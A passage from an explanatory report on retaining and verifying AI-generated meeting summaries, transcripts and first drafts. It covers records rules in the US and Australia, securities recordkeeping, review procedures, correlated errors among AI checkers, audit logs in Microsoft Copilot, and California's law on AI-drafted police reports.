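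Agencies can build in a delay before destroying records. The Department of Energy's version of *General Records Schedule (GRS) 5.2* (2022, updated August 2026) adds a 180-day waiting period for electronic intermediary records. For source documents, the 180 days run from verification. Counting from verification is better, because keeping a recording for 180 days doesn't correct any errors if nobody plays it.

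### How Australia handles drafts and transcripts

The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* treats all AI content that a federal agency creates or receives as a record, including answers that an American agency could class as non-records. Australian agencies can still destroy low-value material without special permission, under a rule called normal administrative practice. Agencies in both countries can therefore often delete an unused chatbot answer, but an Australian agency has to justify the deletion by the record's low value, whereas an American agency can say that the answer was never a record.

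The Australian guidance is more careful about transcripts. In its example, an agency may delete a transcript that is a preliminary draft from a routine, low-level meeting, once the formal minutes have been accepted and captured in the records system. The example wouldn't cover a meeting whose only minutes are an AI summary that nobody has accepted, or a meeting that approved a large payment.

Australian agencies must keep AI outputs that support significant, high-risk or sensitive records, or that they rely on to make decisions. They must also keep outputs that are the main evidence of what happened, particularly where people did little to create or check them. This is nearly the reverse of the shortcut in the American memo, which would allow the source to be discarded as soon as the output exists.

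Agencies can delete most prompts, but when they keep an AI output as an important draft, they may also need to keep the prompt and source material to show how the output was produced. If an agency can't save the inputs it identified as necessary in its risk assessment, the National Archives of Australia suggests reconsidering whether AI is appropriate for the task.

The guidance also covers transcripts that go straight into the records system without review. The title or notes field should indicate that the text is AI-generated and that nobody has confirmed it. Other organizations could easily do the same. In the supplier's case, every later reader would have known from the word "unconfirmed" in the file name that the approval might be wrong, although they still wouldn't have known what the manager said.

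### What brokers and investment advisers have to keep

US broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, have less freedom to decide what to keep and for how long. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 17a-4 requires each firm to keep the communications it sends and receives "relating to its business as such", including internal memos, for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place.

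Neither the SEC nor the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, has written retention rules specifically for AI. PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026) reports that a panel of securities lawyers, compliance executives and technology providers thought existing duties generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work. FINRA likewise describes its rules as technologically neutral in *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report. It also found that the most common use of generative AI among its member firms was summarizing text and extracting information from it.

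FINRA suggests that firms consider storing logs of prompts and outputs and tracking which model version they used and when. These suggestions are for monitoring the tools and don't create a new retention rule. FINRA published its report for 2027 on December 7, 2026. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) states that 25% of member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. It also states that FINRA suggests detailed activity logs for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human involvement.

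Lawyers disagree about whether a prompt is a "communication". Diamond and Sheridan, in *AI Prompts and Responses*, imagine a compliance officer who drafts a supervisory procedure with a personal ChatGPT account. The firm adopts it, and FINRA finds gaps and asks who wrote it, but the officer has kept none of the prompts or responses.

The firm could argue that typing a prompt, like entering a formula in a spreadsheet, isn't a communication. It could also argue that a compliance procedure isn't part of its "business as such", meaning its securities trading. But in February 2026 a brokerage, Arete Wealth Management, failed in federal court with a similar argument about text messages. FINRA also already treats a chatbot's messages to investors as communications by the firm. And the prompts would show how carefully the officer worked, as an internal memo would. Diamond and Sheridan reach no firm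 answer, but they recommend that cautious firms consider limiting staff to approved tools that save prompts and responses.

A meeting summary is easier to classify. If a notetaker emails its summary to colleagues, the email looks like an internal communication regardless of who or what wrote it, so the main question is whether it concerns the firm's business. The recording fits the wording less well because it may never have been sent to anyone. A broker could therefore have to keep a flawed summary for three years but have no clear duty under this clause to keep the recording that would expose the flaw.

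The rule for investment advisers, Rule 204-2, has broader wording. Its definition of a record includes "transcribed information of any type", which the law firm Cooley reads as covering AI-generated notes, summaries and transcripts.

The securities industry wants to keep fewer records. SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms, has asked the SEC to narrow the rules on communications to exclude material such as AI-generated meeting transcripts. It has also asked for a single three-year retention period for brokers and advisers. Advisers currently have to keep communications for five years. Gibson Dunn, a law firm, sets out a proposal that would also exclude AI-generated summaries and recordings from meeting platforms, along with everything people type into AI tools and everything the tools produce.

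The argument for narrower rules rests partly on penalties. SIFMA's *Modernizing SEC Rules to Reflect Today’s Communications Practices* counts more than 90 SEC recordkeeping settlements, with penalties above $2.2 billion, for what it describes as technical violations that did not harm investors. It also argues that firms keep far too much at great expense, but the evidence in SIFMA's *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* (2026) comes from what it calls "small informal surveys" of its own industry. The rules may change. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that the SEC's October agenda included a proposal to clarify or remove the phrase "business as such", so firms should check the current text before setting a retention period.

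### Short retention or long

Where the law leaves a choice, organizations disagree about how long to keep recordings and transcripts after the summary is on file.

The best argument for deleting recordings and transcripts early is that they contain much more than the decisions. Foley's *How Legal and Compliance Can Shape Governance, Retention, and Risk Mitigation* warns that AI tools can pick up side comments, background talk and half-finished thoughts that nobody meant to put on record. Keeping these for years preserves sensitive conversations long after they should have been deleted, and gives an opponent or a hacker more to find. Transcripts also contain errors, which the other side in a dispute may treat as more authoritative than the formal minutes.

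Foley also notes that employees who know they are being recorded may soften what they say or put off raising a problem. This affects every recorded meeting, including the great majority that nobody will ever dispute. If an engineer doesn't mention a safety concern because the recording will be kept for seven years, the meeting is less useful, even if the record of it is complete. Deleting recordings after a few weeks, and telling staff about this, should reduce the problem, though probably not remove it.

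Storage costs are a weaker argument, at least for text. A 7,500-word transcript takes up about 45 kilobytes, so 10,000 of them would take up less than half a gigabyte. Video is much larger. The serious expense is paying people to search and review the material later.

The best argument for keeping sources longer is that errors in summaries often come to light late. If a summary omits a condition on a payment, the omission causes no trouble until someone asks for the money. By then the people who attended the meeting have forgotten the details or left, and without the recording the company has only one person's memory to set against the summary in its own file. If the company still has the recording, it can use it to correct the summary. A deleted recording can't be recovered, whereas one kept too long can still be deleted.

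Early deletion reduces legal exposure only if the recording is more damaging than the summary. In the supplier's case, the company deleted a recording that would have helped it and kept the summary, which helped the supplier. Nobody can know in advance which recordings will help, so a policy of early deletion will destroy some helpful evidence along with the harmful kind.

Much of the disagreement goes away if someone checks the summary before the recording is deleted. Foley, which makes a strong case against indefinite retention, also recommends human review before a summary circulates. After a good review, the recording is worth much less, and concerns about privacy and candor should usually outweigh the value of keeping it. Without a review, deleting the recording early removes the means of finding errors in the summary. A company that can't get its staff to review summaries should therefore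 keep recordings longer than one that can.

The transcript and audio of a meeting keep some value even after someone has reviewed the summary. A reviewer checks the points that look important that week, and a dispute two years later may depend on a different sentence. For decisions about money, rights or duties, there is a good case for keeping the transcript as long as the record that relies on it, and for deleting the audio, which is more intrusive, once someone has checked the transcript's key passages against it. For a weekly status meeting, a few weeks is plenty for both.

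A legal hold overrides whatever periods an organization picks.

### The supplier's file under these rules

The company in the supplier's case is private, so the federal rules don't bind it, but they can still be used to sort what the meeting produced. The table applies them as if the company were a US agency and assumes that the notetaker saved a transcript.

| Item | Status | When it could go |
|---|---|---|
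| Summary in the contract file | A record: staff filed it and relied on it for a payment | When the schedule for the contract file allows |
| Transcript | A record, and not intermediary, because it contains a condition that the summary lacks | When the schedule for evidence of the decision allows |
| Recording | Perhaps intermediary, if the transcript is complete and accurate | After someone has confirmed the transcript and no business use remains |
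| Reminder to book a follow-up call | Transitory | After the call |
| An attendee's private notes, never shared or used | Not a record | At any time |

The rule is hard to apply in the second row because a records officer can apply it correctly only after finding the error in the summary. The transcript is protected because it contains the "if", but an officer who has read only the summary has no reason to think anything is missing, and could in good faith class the transcript as intermediary and delete it.

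A longer fixed retention period wouldn't necessarily have helped the company either. If it had adopted the Department of Energy's 180 days, the recording would still have been deleted about three months before the supplier sued.

A rule that tied deletion to an event would have worked better. The payment depended on the legal team's view of the indemnity clause, so the company could have kept the recording until someone confirmed the entry against it, and required that check before paying or closing the question. The check would have given the manager or a lawyer a reason to look at the line, and they would probably have asked why it was marked "approved" when the legal team had not yet answered.

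## Checking a summary before it is filed

Nobody checked the summary in the supplier's case, though it would have taken a few minutes while the recording still existed. A reviewer would also have needed a method, because someone who asks only whether a summary seems reasonable will miss errors of this kind.

### The review procedure

A review can follow five steps:

1. List the statements that carry consequences: decisions, sums, dates, names, conditions and commitments.
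2. Trace each one to the passage of the recording or document behind it, and compare the two.
3. Go back to the source and look for anything important that the summary leaves out.
4. Correct the summary from the source, not from memory, which is a weak check even for someone who attended.
5. Sign and date the summary, noting which entries the review covered and which source the reviewer used.

Making the list first keeps the reviewer from spending the time on style. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation* found that clinicians often corrected names, medication doses and test details, but also turned paragraphs into bullet lists and moved text between sections. Reformatting like this can take up a ten-minute review and leave the facts unchecked.

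The reviewer of a meeting summary should trace its claims back to the recording. *Automatic Transcription in Policing Contexts* measured an error rate of 10.3% in a speech recognition system. About 60% of the errors were wrong words, and two-thirds of those sounded moderately or very similar to the right ones. Someone who reads only the transcript may have no reason to doubt such a word. Playing the key sentence before reading it may help, since a similar-sounding word on the page can influence what the reviewer hears.

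A reviewer checking for omissions has to start from the source, because a condition left out of the summary can't be found by tracing the summary's statements. The reviewer can listen to the recording of each important discussion from start to finish. Searching the transcript for "if", "unless", "until", "subject to" and "not yet" takes seconds and will find many conditions, but will miss one phrased as "let's see what legal thinks".

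The table applies the procedure to the supplier's summary, assuming that someone reviews it in the first week.

| Item | In the summary | In the recording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | The supplier | The supplier | Correct |
| Sum | $240,000 | $240,000 | Correct |
| Decision | Payment approved | The company "could" pay | Wrong |
| Condition | None | If the legal team clears the indemnity clause | Missing |
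| Payment date | None | None | Nothing to correct |

The reviewer changes the entry to "The company could pay the supplier $240,000 if the legal team clears the indemnity clause." The reviewer would have to play the rest of the recording before adding that nobody approved a payment, because that claim covers the whole meeting.

One named person should sign the summary. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026) proposes a named human owner for every AI output, because otherwise it is unclear who is accountable when something goes wrong. This proposal is untested. A signature is of little use to a later reader unless the signer also records what they did, for example "Payment entry checked against the recording, rest not checked."

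### Whether people check, and what they catch

Many people check only when something looks wrong. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify a language model's answers, 51% said they do so selectively, and 11% said they never do. Several of the selective checkers relied on intuition, and one verified answers only if they seemed wrong or unclear. That habit would catch the line about the patient who "reports no fun" but not the one about the approved payment. The figures are self-reported, so they probably overstate how often participants check.

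Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, logged how 77 participants used a model whose answers contained planted misinformation. Those who caught and corrected the errors tended to read the task carefully and move through the material in small steps. Those who missed them more often copied and pasted, skipped the initial reading or kept going back to the model. Some accepted false information even after hesitating over it. The study found associations, so it can't show that making careless users read more slowly would help them catch errors.

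A proper review removes many errors. *For the record* cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed notes produced by speech recognition. But misheard words are probably among the easier errors to catch, and the same paper warns that omissions may be particularly hard to identify.

In a small audit of AI-drafted discharge notes, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found one fabrication and six omissions in 50 drafts. The fabrication recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed it, and the least experienced left it in. The researchers also checked the omissions against notes that the same six physicians had written without AI, and in 21 of 36 cases the physician had left out the same item. They took this as a sign that the items were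 not critical to safety. That may be right, but it also means that a reviewer may not notice when a draft lacks something he or she would have left out anyway.

Review takes time that organizations may not have planned for. Parker reports that some social workers spent a few minutes checking AI transcriptions while others spent hours, and that it is unclear how much checking is needed or how well it works. In the simulations that *For the record* cites, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. At that pace, 10,000 summaries a month would take 750 hours, or nearly five people working full time. Parker argues that some of the time these tools save must be reserved for checking their output. An organization that has already cut staff or raised caseloads no longer has that time available.

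### Warnings, source links and highlighting

A notice that AI can make mistakes is the easiest aid to add, but it has the weakest evidence. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies of people using AI for tasks such as choosing a car or working out a diagnosis. The review focuses on tools that an organization provides, including assistants that answer employees' questions, but few studies had tested those directly, so most of the evidence comes from similar tasks. None of the 18 used meeting summaries.

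The review distinguishes between skepticism (recognizing that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it against another source), and reliance (letting it affect a decision). People can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or check it and still miss the error. All 18 studies examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined skepticism. Researchers therefore know much more about whether people acted on wrong answers than about whether they checked them first.

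In one of the reviewed trials, medical students who saw the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes followed its diagnostic advice about as much as students who saw no warning. Another experiment, with 400 participants, tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but generally did not help people tell good advice from bad. Descriptions of where a particular AI tends to fail did improve error detection, across three kinds of task. A notice reading "This tool sometimes drops conditions and lists proposals as decisions" is therefore likely to work better than a general disclaimer, and is no harder to add.

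The evidence for linking to sources is stronger. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports experiments in which showing sources reduced people's reliance on wrong answers and increased their reliance on right ones. Blanchard and colleagues note that explanations from the AI increased reliance on both. They suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make it seem complete.

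Some notetakers can link each sentence of a summary to a timestamp in the recording. This should help for the same reason, though those experiments concerned sources for answers to questions. If playback starts at "$240,000" and the manager gave the condition ten seconds earlier, the reviewer hears the right sum and moves on without hearing the condition. Starting playback half a minute earlier would reduce that risk. The links can't direct the reviewer to an objection that the summary omits.

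Software can also highlight sentences that may be wrong. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) gave 12 people AI answers about fictional company documents, with errors planted in some of the answers, and quizzed them on what the documents said. Participants could open the documents but had five minutes for each set of three questions.

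| Display | Quiz answers correct |
|---|---|
| No highlighting | 78.1% |
| Suspect sentences in one color | 84.4% |
| Separate colors for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% |
| Separate colors plus a written explanation | 86.9% |

Highlighting clearly helped, but the differences among the three highlighted displays were too small to be sure of. Participants tended to rank the displays with more information as more useful, although the explanations did not measurably improve accuracy. Participants also opened the source documents less often with explanations, about 9 times per 20 answers compared with 12 for the two-color display. The drop is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the worry that people read the explanation instead of the source.

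The software performed unusually well, flagging all 104 planted errors in the full set of materials, yet participants using the best display still got one question in eight wrong. The software also flagged 19 of 501 error-free sentences. At that rate, if false alarms were independent, more than half of all error-free 20-sentence summaries would contain at least one highlighted sentence, and reviewers might learn to ignore the highlighting. Wrong highlights may also make reviewers less accurate. When the researchers deliberately switched some labels in a follow-up, participants scored 78.6% on the affected items and 90.0% on the others, although the two sets contained different questions.

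### A second model as checker

The software in that experiment was a language model, GPT-5, which had also written the answers it was checking. The usual method is to break a summary into single claims and ask a model whether the source supports each one. A capable model given the transcript might well detect that "could pay if" does not support "approved". It can also check more summaries than any team of reviewers could.

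The check can still fail because both models use the same transcript. If speech recognition turned "can't" into "can", the model that writes the summary and the model that checks it will both get "can". Giving the checker the audio would help. A claim-by-claim check also starts from the summary, so it can miss omissions, just as a person working in that direction can. To catch them, the organization can ask a model to list every condition and objection in the transcript first, then look for each one in the summary.

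Models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded another, it tended to overrate models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer.

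How much this weakens a check depends on two quantities, which Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out in a formula. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is zero when the errors are unrelated. The share of false claims that both accept is then

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

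Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors are unrelated, 0.5% of false claims get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, 2.1% do. If the weaker model makes all the same errors as the better one, 5% get past both, which is no improvement over using the better model alone.

Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.25 between the text answers of 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims. The models were judging fixed statements, not comparing a summary with its transcript, so the 13.3% shouldn't be applied to notetakers. The formula applies to any pair of checkers, human or machine.

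There is only weak evidence for the common advice to buy the checker from a different company. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors on two sets of multiple-choice questions. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that AI judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. Gorbett and colleagues tested different model families using readings of the models' internal activity. Mixing families reduced the correlation, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one reading method and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. The checker's accuracy is likely to matter more than whether it comes from a different company or model family.

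Each added judge helps less than the last because the judges' errors are correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges. By the standard formula for averaging correlated votes, ten such judges provide about as much evidence as three and a half independent ones.

Presenting a statement and its opposite separately to both models can reveal some shared errors, even when nobody knows the right answer. For example, the statements might be "the company approved the payment unconditionally" and "the company did not approve the payment unconditionally". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so if both models accept both statements, they share an error. But the test misses the error when a model accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, because those answers are consistent with each other.

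Some checks don't use a language model. Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, describe software that searches the source for each extracted value, looks for it near an expected label such as "Total", and tests whether the parts of an invoice add up. They work for a company that sells such a system, and the performance figures in their example are invented for illustration. The method is sound for what it covers, and would catch a deadline or a sum that appears nowhere in the transcript. But it would pass the supplier's summary, because the manager did say "$240,000".

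The benefit of an automatic check also depends on how good the summaries already are. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025) compared meeting summaries made with and without a fact-verification step. The step had limited benefit with the strong model used in the main experiments, though the researchers thought it might matter more with weaker models or harder meetings.

### Choosing among several versions

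Fang and colleagues at Meta built a system that generates several answers and picks the most typical one, because correct content should recur across answers while fabrications vary. Four models each write four versions of an interpretation of a regulation. Software scores every pair for similarity of meaning and wording, then selects the version with the highest average score. If even that score falls below a threshold, the system gives no answer and flags the question as ambiguous.

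In Meta's test, legal experts who didn't know which text was which preferred the system's version to a human expert's in 30 of 37 comparisons. The system's texts contradicted the source in 2.5% of cases, compared with 4.7% for the human texts, and missed key sections in 0.8%, compared with 28%. Much of the gap in missed sections arose because human experts define a term once for a whole document, and reviewers who saw only an extract counted the definition as missing. The system did worse on one measure that matters for records, with uncited references in 25.2% of its texts, compared with 12.4% of the human texts.

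The method depends on the versions making different errors. In an example with 16 versions, Fang and colleagues calculate that raising the correlation between versions from the same model from zero to 0.5 raises the chance of selecting a false answer from about one in 100 million to about one in 10,000. Versions may be much more likely to omit the same condition than to fabricate the same detail. Every model may miss a condition that the manager mentions only once, so 13 of 16 summaries might leave it out. The software would then select one of the 13 and discard the three that included it.

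When AI writes several versions of a meeting summary, the differences between them may be more useful than the version chosen as best. If three of 16 versions mention the legal team, a reviewer should play the part of the recording they describe. Complete agreement shows only that the models produced similar text, which they would also do if the transcript were wrong.

### How many errors get through

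This example uses illustrative figures for an organization that produces 10,000 AI summaries a month, of which 2%, or 200, contain a material error. Reviewers check every summary and catch 60% of these errors, so they correct 120 summaries and file 80 false records. After a year, the files hold 960 false records, all signed by a reviewer. The table shows how the number filed each month changes with the method of review.

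| Review of 10,000 summaries | Errors caught | False records filed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers check all of them and catch 60% of errors | 120 | 80 |
| Reviewers check a random half and catch 60% of the errors there | 60 | 140 |
| Reviewers and an automated checker each catch 60%, with unrelated misses | 168 | 32 |
| The same, with misses correlated at 0.25 | 156 | 44 |
| The same, but both miss exactly the same errors | 120 | 80 |

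The organization can't tell which row of this table applies to it, because it doesn't know its own values for the 2% and the 60%. It can estimate the error rate that remains after review by closely comparing a random sample of filed summaries with their sources. Suppose it wants to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of filed summaries contain a material error. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance that n randomly chosen summaries were all free of material errors would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. The organization therefore has to check 299 summaries and find no material error in any of them. It would need practically the same number whether it filed 10,000 or 100,000 summaries a month.

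An organization can fail this test even when its error rate is below the limit. If 80 of 10,000 records are false, the true rate is 0.8%, which is acceptable, but a sample of 299 would contain no errors only about 9% of the time. To pass three times in four, the organization would need a true rate of about 0.1%. It can choose a plan that allows one error, which requires checking 473 summaries, but it has to choose before it starts. If it finds an error and then adds summaries until the result looks acceptable, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

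A sample of 299 is also only enough if the people checking it find every error. If they catch only 60%, as the ordinary reviewers do, they need 498 clean summaries to support the same claim. Sample checks should therefore be slower than routine ones, with someone playing the whole recording. For 50-minute meetings, 299 recordings take about 250 hours to play. The organization also has to draw the sample before its deletion schedule removes the recordings. If a recording has already been deleted, its summary can't simply be swapped for one that is easier to check.

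A sample with no errors is evidence about summaries overall, but it can be weak evidence about a particular type. If 5% of the summaries concern contracts, a sample of 299 will include about 15 of them, and finding no errors in those 15 is compatible with an error rate of 18% among contract summaries. An organization that cares most about contracts needs a separate sample of 299 contract summaries.

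## Keeping the sources, drafts and logs behind a summary

Someone who opens a contract file two years after a reviewer corrected its AI summary can't tell the corrected sentences from ones nobody checked. That reader needs to know which sources the tool used, what it wrote first and what people changed. The organization has to save this information when the summary is written and reviewed, because recordings, drafts and logs can all disappear within months.

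### A provenance entry for the supplier's summary

The table shows an entry that the company in the supplier's case could have kept if someone had checked the payment line two days after the meeting. The dates and identifiers are illustrative.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Recording 0412, March 3, 2026, 10:00 to 10:50, with its SHA-256 hash. Keep until the payment question is closed. |
| Transcript | Version 1, straight from the notetaker's speech recognition |
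| Passage behind the payment line | 31:40 to 32:05: "We could pay them $240,000 if the legal team clears the indemnity clause." |
| Tool and model | The notetaker's name and release, plus the model name and version from the vendor's log |
| Prompt and settings | Company template "Decisions and actions", version 4, no extra instructions |
| Time of first output | March 3, 2026, 10:52 |
| First output | "Payment of $240,000 to the supplier: approved." Full summary saved unchanged. |
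| Human edits | March 5, user 4471: "approved" replaced with the conditional wording. Reason: condition missing. |
| Approver | User 4471, March 5, 14:10. Payment entry checked against the recording, rest not checked. |
| Later changes | April 20, user 2086: note added that the legal team has not cleared the clause. Earlier wording still readable. |

With these items, a later reader can trace a mistake to its source. If the recording contains the "if" and the transcript doesn't, speech recognition lost it. If the transcript contains it and the first output doesn't, the model dropped it. If the first output was right and the filed version is wrong, a person introduced the error while editing. Each of these problems has a different fix, and the company can't tell from the final summary alone which one it needs.

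The pointer to the source has to lead to the version that was summarized, even after files are moved or edited. A link to a shared folder breaks when someone reorganizes the folder, and a link to a document that people are still editing may open a different version from the one the tool summarized. A file identifier, a version number and a hash together avoid both problems. The pointer is useful only while the source exists, so the entry should also give the source's deletion date or the event that allows deletion.

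Quoting the passage in the entry takes little effort and preserves the manager's sentence if the company deletes the recording by mistake. The quotation is weaker evidence than the recording because the reviewer chose where it starts and stops. If the manager withdrew the offer ten minutes later, quoting only the offer would mislead readers even though the quotation was accurate.

Software can fill in most of these fields, but people have to supply the reason for an edit and the scope of a check. This takes a minute or two for a contract and isn't worth doing for a weekly status meeting. If a vendor won't disclose the model version, the entry should record that, since a blank field might mean nobody asked.

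Some organizations capture everything first and sort it later. The Department of the Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection* (2025) tells the owners of AI systems to capture input, output, iterations and feedback. The memo is not entirely consistent, because one paragraph tells owners to retain all user interactions as official records, while another tells them to identify which parts of an interaction qualify. The second instruction is easier to follow and fits better with the later memo from the National Archives, under which many prompts are not records. Automatic capture has a practical advantage whichever reading is right, because nobody knows on the day of a meeting which line people will later dispute.

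### Why nobody can recreate the summary later

Saving only the recording and the prompt may not be enough to answer later questions about a summary, because running the prompt again can produce a different one. A language model calculates probabilities for the next word, and most products choose among the likely words partly at random, so two runs on the same transcript can diverge after a single word. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft on AI in drug manufacturing from an international group of medicines inspectorates, distinguishes models that always give the same output for the same input from those that might not, and puts language models in the second group.

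Turning down the model's randomness helps only a little in reproducing a summary, because vendors replace models, retire old versions and change the hidden instructions that a product adds to the user's prompt. If a company reruns its template nine months later, the product may have changed almost entirely, even if its name is the same.

Suppose the notetaker drops the manager's condition in 80% of runs, so a rerun has a one-in-five chance of including it. If the rerun includes it, the company has two contradictory summaries, and the new one doesn't show what staff read in March and relied on. If the rerun also omits the condition, that is no evidence about what the manager said. Anyone who wants to know what the manager said should read the transcript, if it still exists. Reruns are useful for estimating how often the tool makes a particular error.

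### Logs of access and logs of content

An access log records who used a tool, when they used it and which files it opened. A content log records the prompt and the answer. Vendors and administrators may call either one an audit log. An organization that has only an access log can prove, for example, that an AI notetaker ran on March 3, but not what it wrote.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft programs, illustrates the split. Microsoft says that any organization with auditing switched on automatically gets Copilot entries in its audit log. An entry can include the user, the time, the program, the files or emails Copilot opened, and the model's name and version. It lists each prompt and response by an identification number but leaves out the text. CIAOPS's *Copilot audit logs in Purview* (2026) says the entry shows "that a conversation happened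 and what files it touched" (Purview is Microsoft's compliance portal).

A records officer could easily misread this, because another Microsoft page describes prompts and responses as "captured in the unified audit log", which suggests that the log contains their text. The same page directs readers to a separate Purview tool to view that text. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros (2024) traced the text to compliance copies stored as mail items, and found that some of Copilot's responses were encoded and had to be decoded before people could read them. Microsoft may have changed this since, so an organization should try retrieving a conversation before it needs one.

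Microsoft says the audit log for assistants that a company builds in Copilot Studio contains only an identifier for each conversation. Administrators can also set retention policies that prevent Microsoft's system from keeping users' messages and the responses, so a company could have a complete log of its conversations without any of their text.

The file references are also limited, because Microsoft's list of common fields includes a file's name, address and identifier but no version number. If Copilot summarized a draft contract in March and a lawyer rewrote the draft in April, the log entry would lead a later reader to the April text. The summary would look wrong even if it accurately reflected the March draft.

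Access logs also expire. *Control 3.1*, a third-party guide to Copilot auditing, reports that Microsoft keeps Copilot entries for 180 days unless the customer sets up a longer policy, even on the premium tier, where email and file logs last a year. A company on that tier could reasonably but wrongly assume that its Copilot logs last as long. Microsoft also keeps logs for other companies' AI applications for 180 days, and charges for them by the number of entries. In the supplier's case, the recording would disappear on day 60 and the log on day 180, both before the lawsuit arrived around day 270.

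According to a Microsoft training guide, which may predate the current product, the system doesn't support auditing of Copilot in Teams when transcripts are off. An organization that turns transcripts off for privacy could therefore lose both the text of the meeting and the evidence that someone used AI on it. In 2025, a flaw also let Copilot open some files without leaving an audit entry. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* lists the flaw as reportedly fixed that August. A missing entry from before the fix therefore doesn't prove that nobody used AI on a file.

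Organizations that use Google Workspace or Zoom also have to settle with their administrators where the text of a summary is stored, how long the text and the log are kept, whether the log records the model version, and whether a meeting's host can delete everything at once. The best test is to hold a dummy meeting, edit the AI summary, wait a month, and ask an administrator who wasn't at the meeting to produce the original version.

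### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

The argument over saving first drafts has gone furthest in policing. Axon, which makes body cameras, sells a tool called Draft One that writes a report from the transcript of the camera's audio. The officer is expected to edit the draft before exporting it. In 2025 the EFF, a US digital rights group, examined police reports, software settings and Axon's own manuals. It found that readers often could not tell whether the AI or the officer had written a given part of a report. Axon promotes the tool's audit log as its main transparency measure, but the EFF obtained examples and found that they revealed little about how officers used the tool.

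In Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon defends Draft One by saying it mirrors how police have always written reports. Departments save only the final, approved report, and the officer remains responsible for all of it. Axon is right that this is the custom. Few people would want every officer's half-finished sentences in evidence, and organizations don't usually keep a manager's crossed-out minutes either.

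An AI draft is less comparable to an officer's own draft than it looks, because the officer's draft and final report come from the same witness, while the AI draft comes from software that had only the audio. For example, a final report might state that a man reached toward his waistband. If that sentence is missing from the AI's draft, the officer added it, presumably from having seen it. If it is already in the AI's draft and nobody on the recording mentions a waistband, the software made it up and the officer didn't remove it. The final report would be identical in both cases, so only the first draft would show whether the officer or the software added the sentence.

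This matters because many people treat the report as the account of what happened. Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association, quoted by the California Senate, said that police narratives often "become the default truth, even when they contain errors or biases." According to the EFF, the prosecuting attorney's office in King County, Washington, decided not to accept any police narratives written with AI help, though it hoped they would become reliable in time.

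California chose to regulate the tools instead. Supporters say the tools save time, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025), and the law still lets officers use them. The public defenders' association sponsored the bill, which passed the Assembly 50 to 17, according to the California Legislature's *SB 524* (2025). The governor signed it on October 10, 2025. Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* calls California the first state to make officers disclose that they used AI to draft a report.

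California's *Penal Code section 13663* now contains the law's four main duties:

- **Disclosure.** The report names every AI program that helped write it and states prominently that AI wrote it fully or in part. The notice can go on each page or in the body of the text.
- **Signature.** The officer signs to verify having reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct.
- **First draft.** The agency keeps the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report.
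- **Audit trail.** For the same period, the agency keeps a log that identifies at least the person who used the AI and any video or audio footage that went into the report.

Police could object that a defense lawyer might present a mistake in a draft as the officer's earlier story, even though the officer corrected it. Under the law, no draft counts as the officer's statement; only the official report can. The defense can still use the draft to argue that the officer signed the AI's account without changing it.

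The law requires rather little compared with the supplier's provenance entry. It doesn't require a record of the prompt, the settings, the model version or the time the officer spent editing, and the Assembly narrowed the audit-trail duty before passing the bill. Comparing the first draft with the final report shows what changed, but not who suggested a change or when. If the officer discards the first draft and generates another, the section, as worded, covers only the first. The section also requires the agency to identify the footage but doesn't say how long to keep it. Depending on its other retention rules, a department could comply fully and still delete the video, keeping only its name, the draft and the report.

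If a legislature can require only one item to be kept, the first draft is probably the right choice. It costs almost nothing to store, software can save it automatically, and nobody can recreate it later. Companies could adopt the same rule for AI summaries of meetings about money or contracts.

### Original data in drug manufacturing

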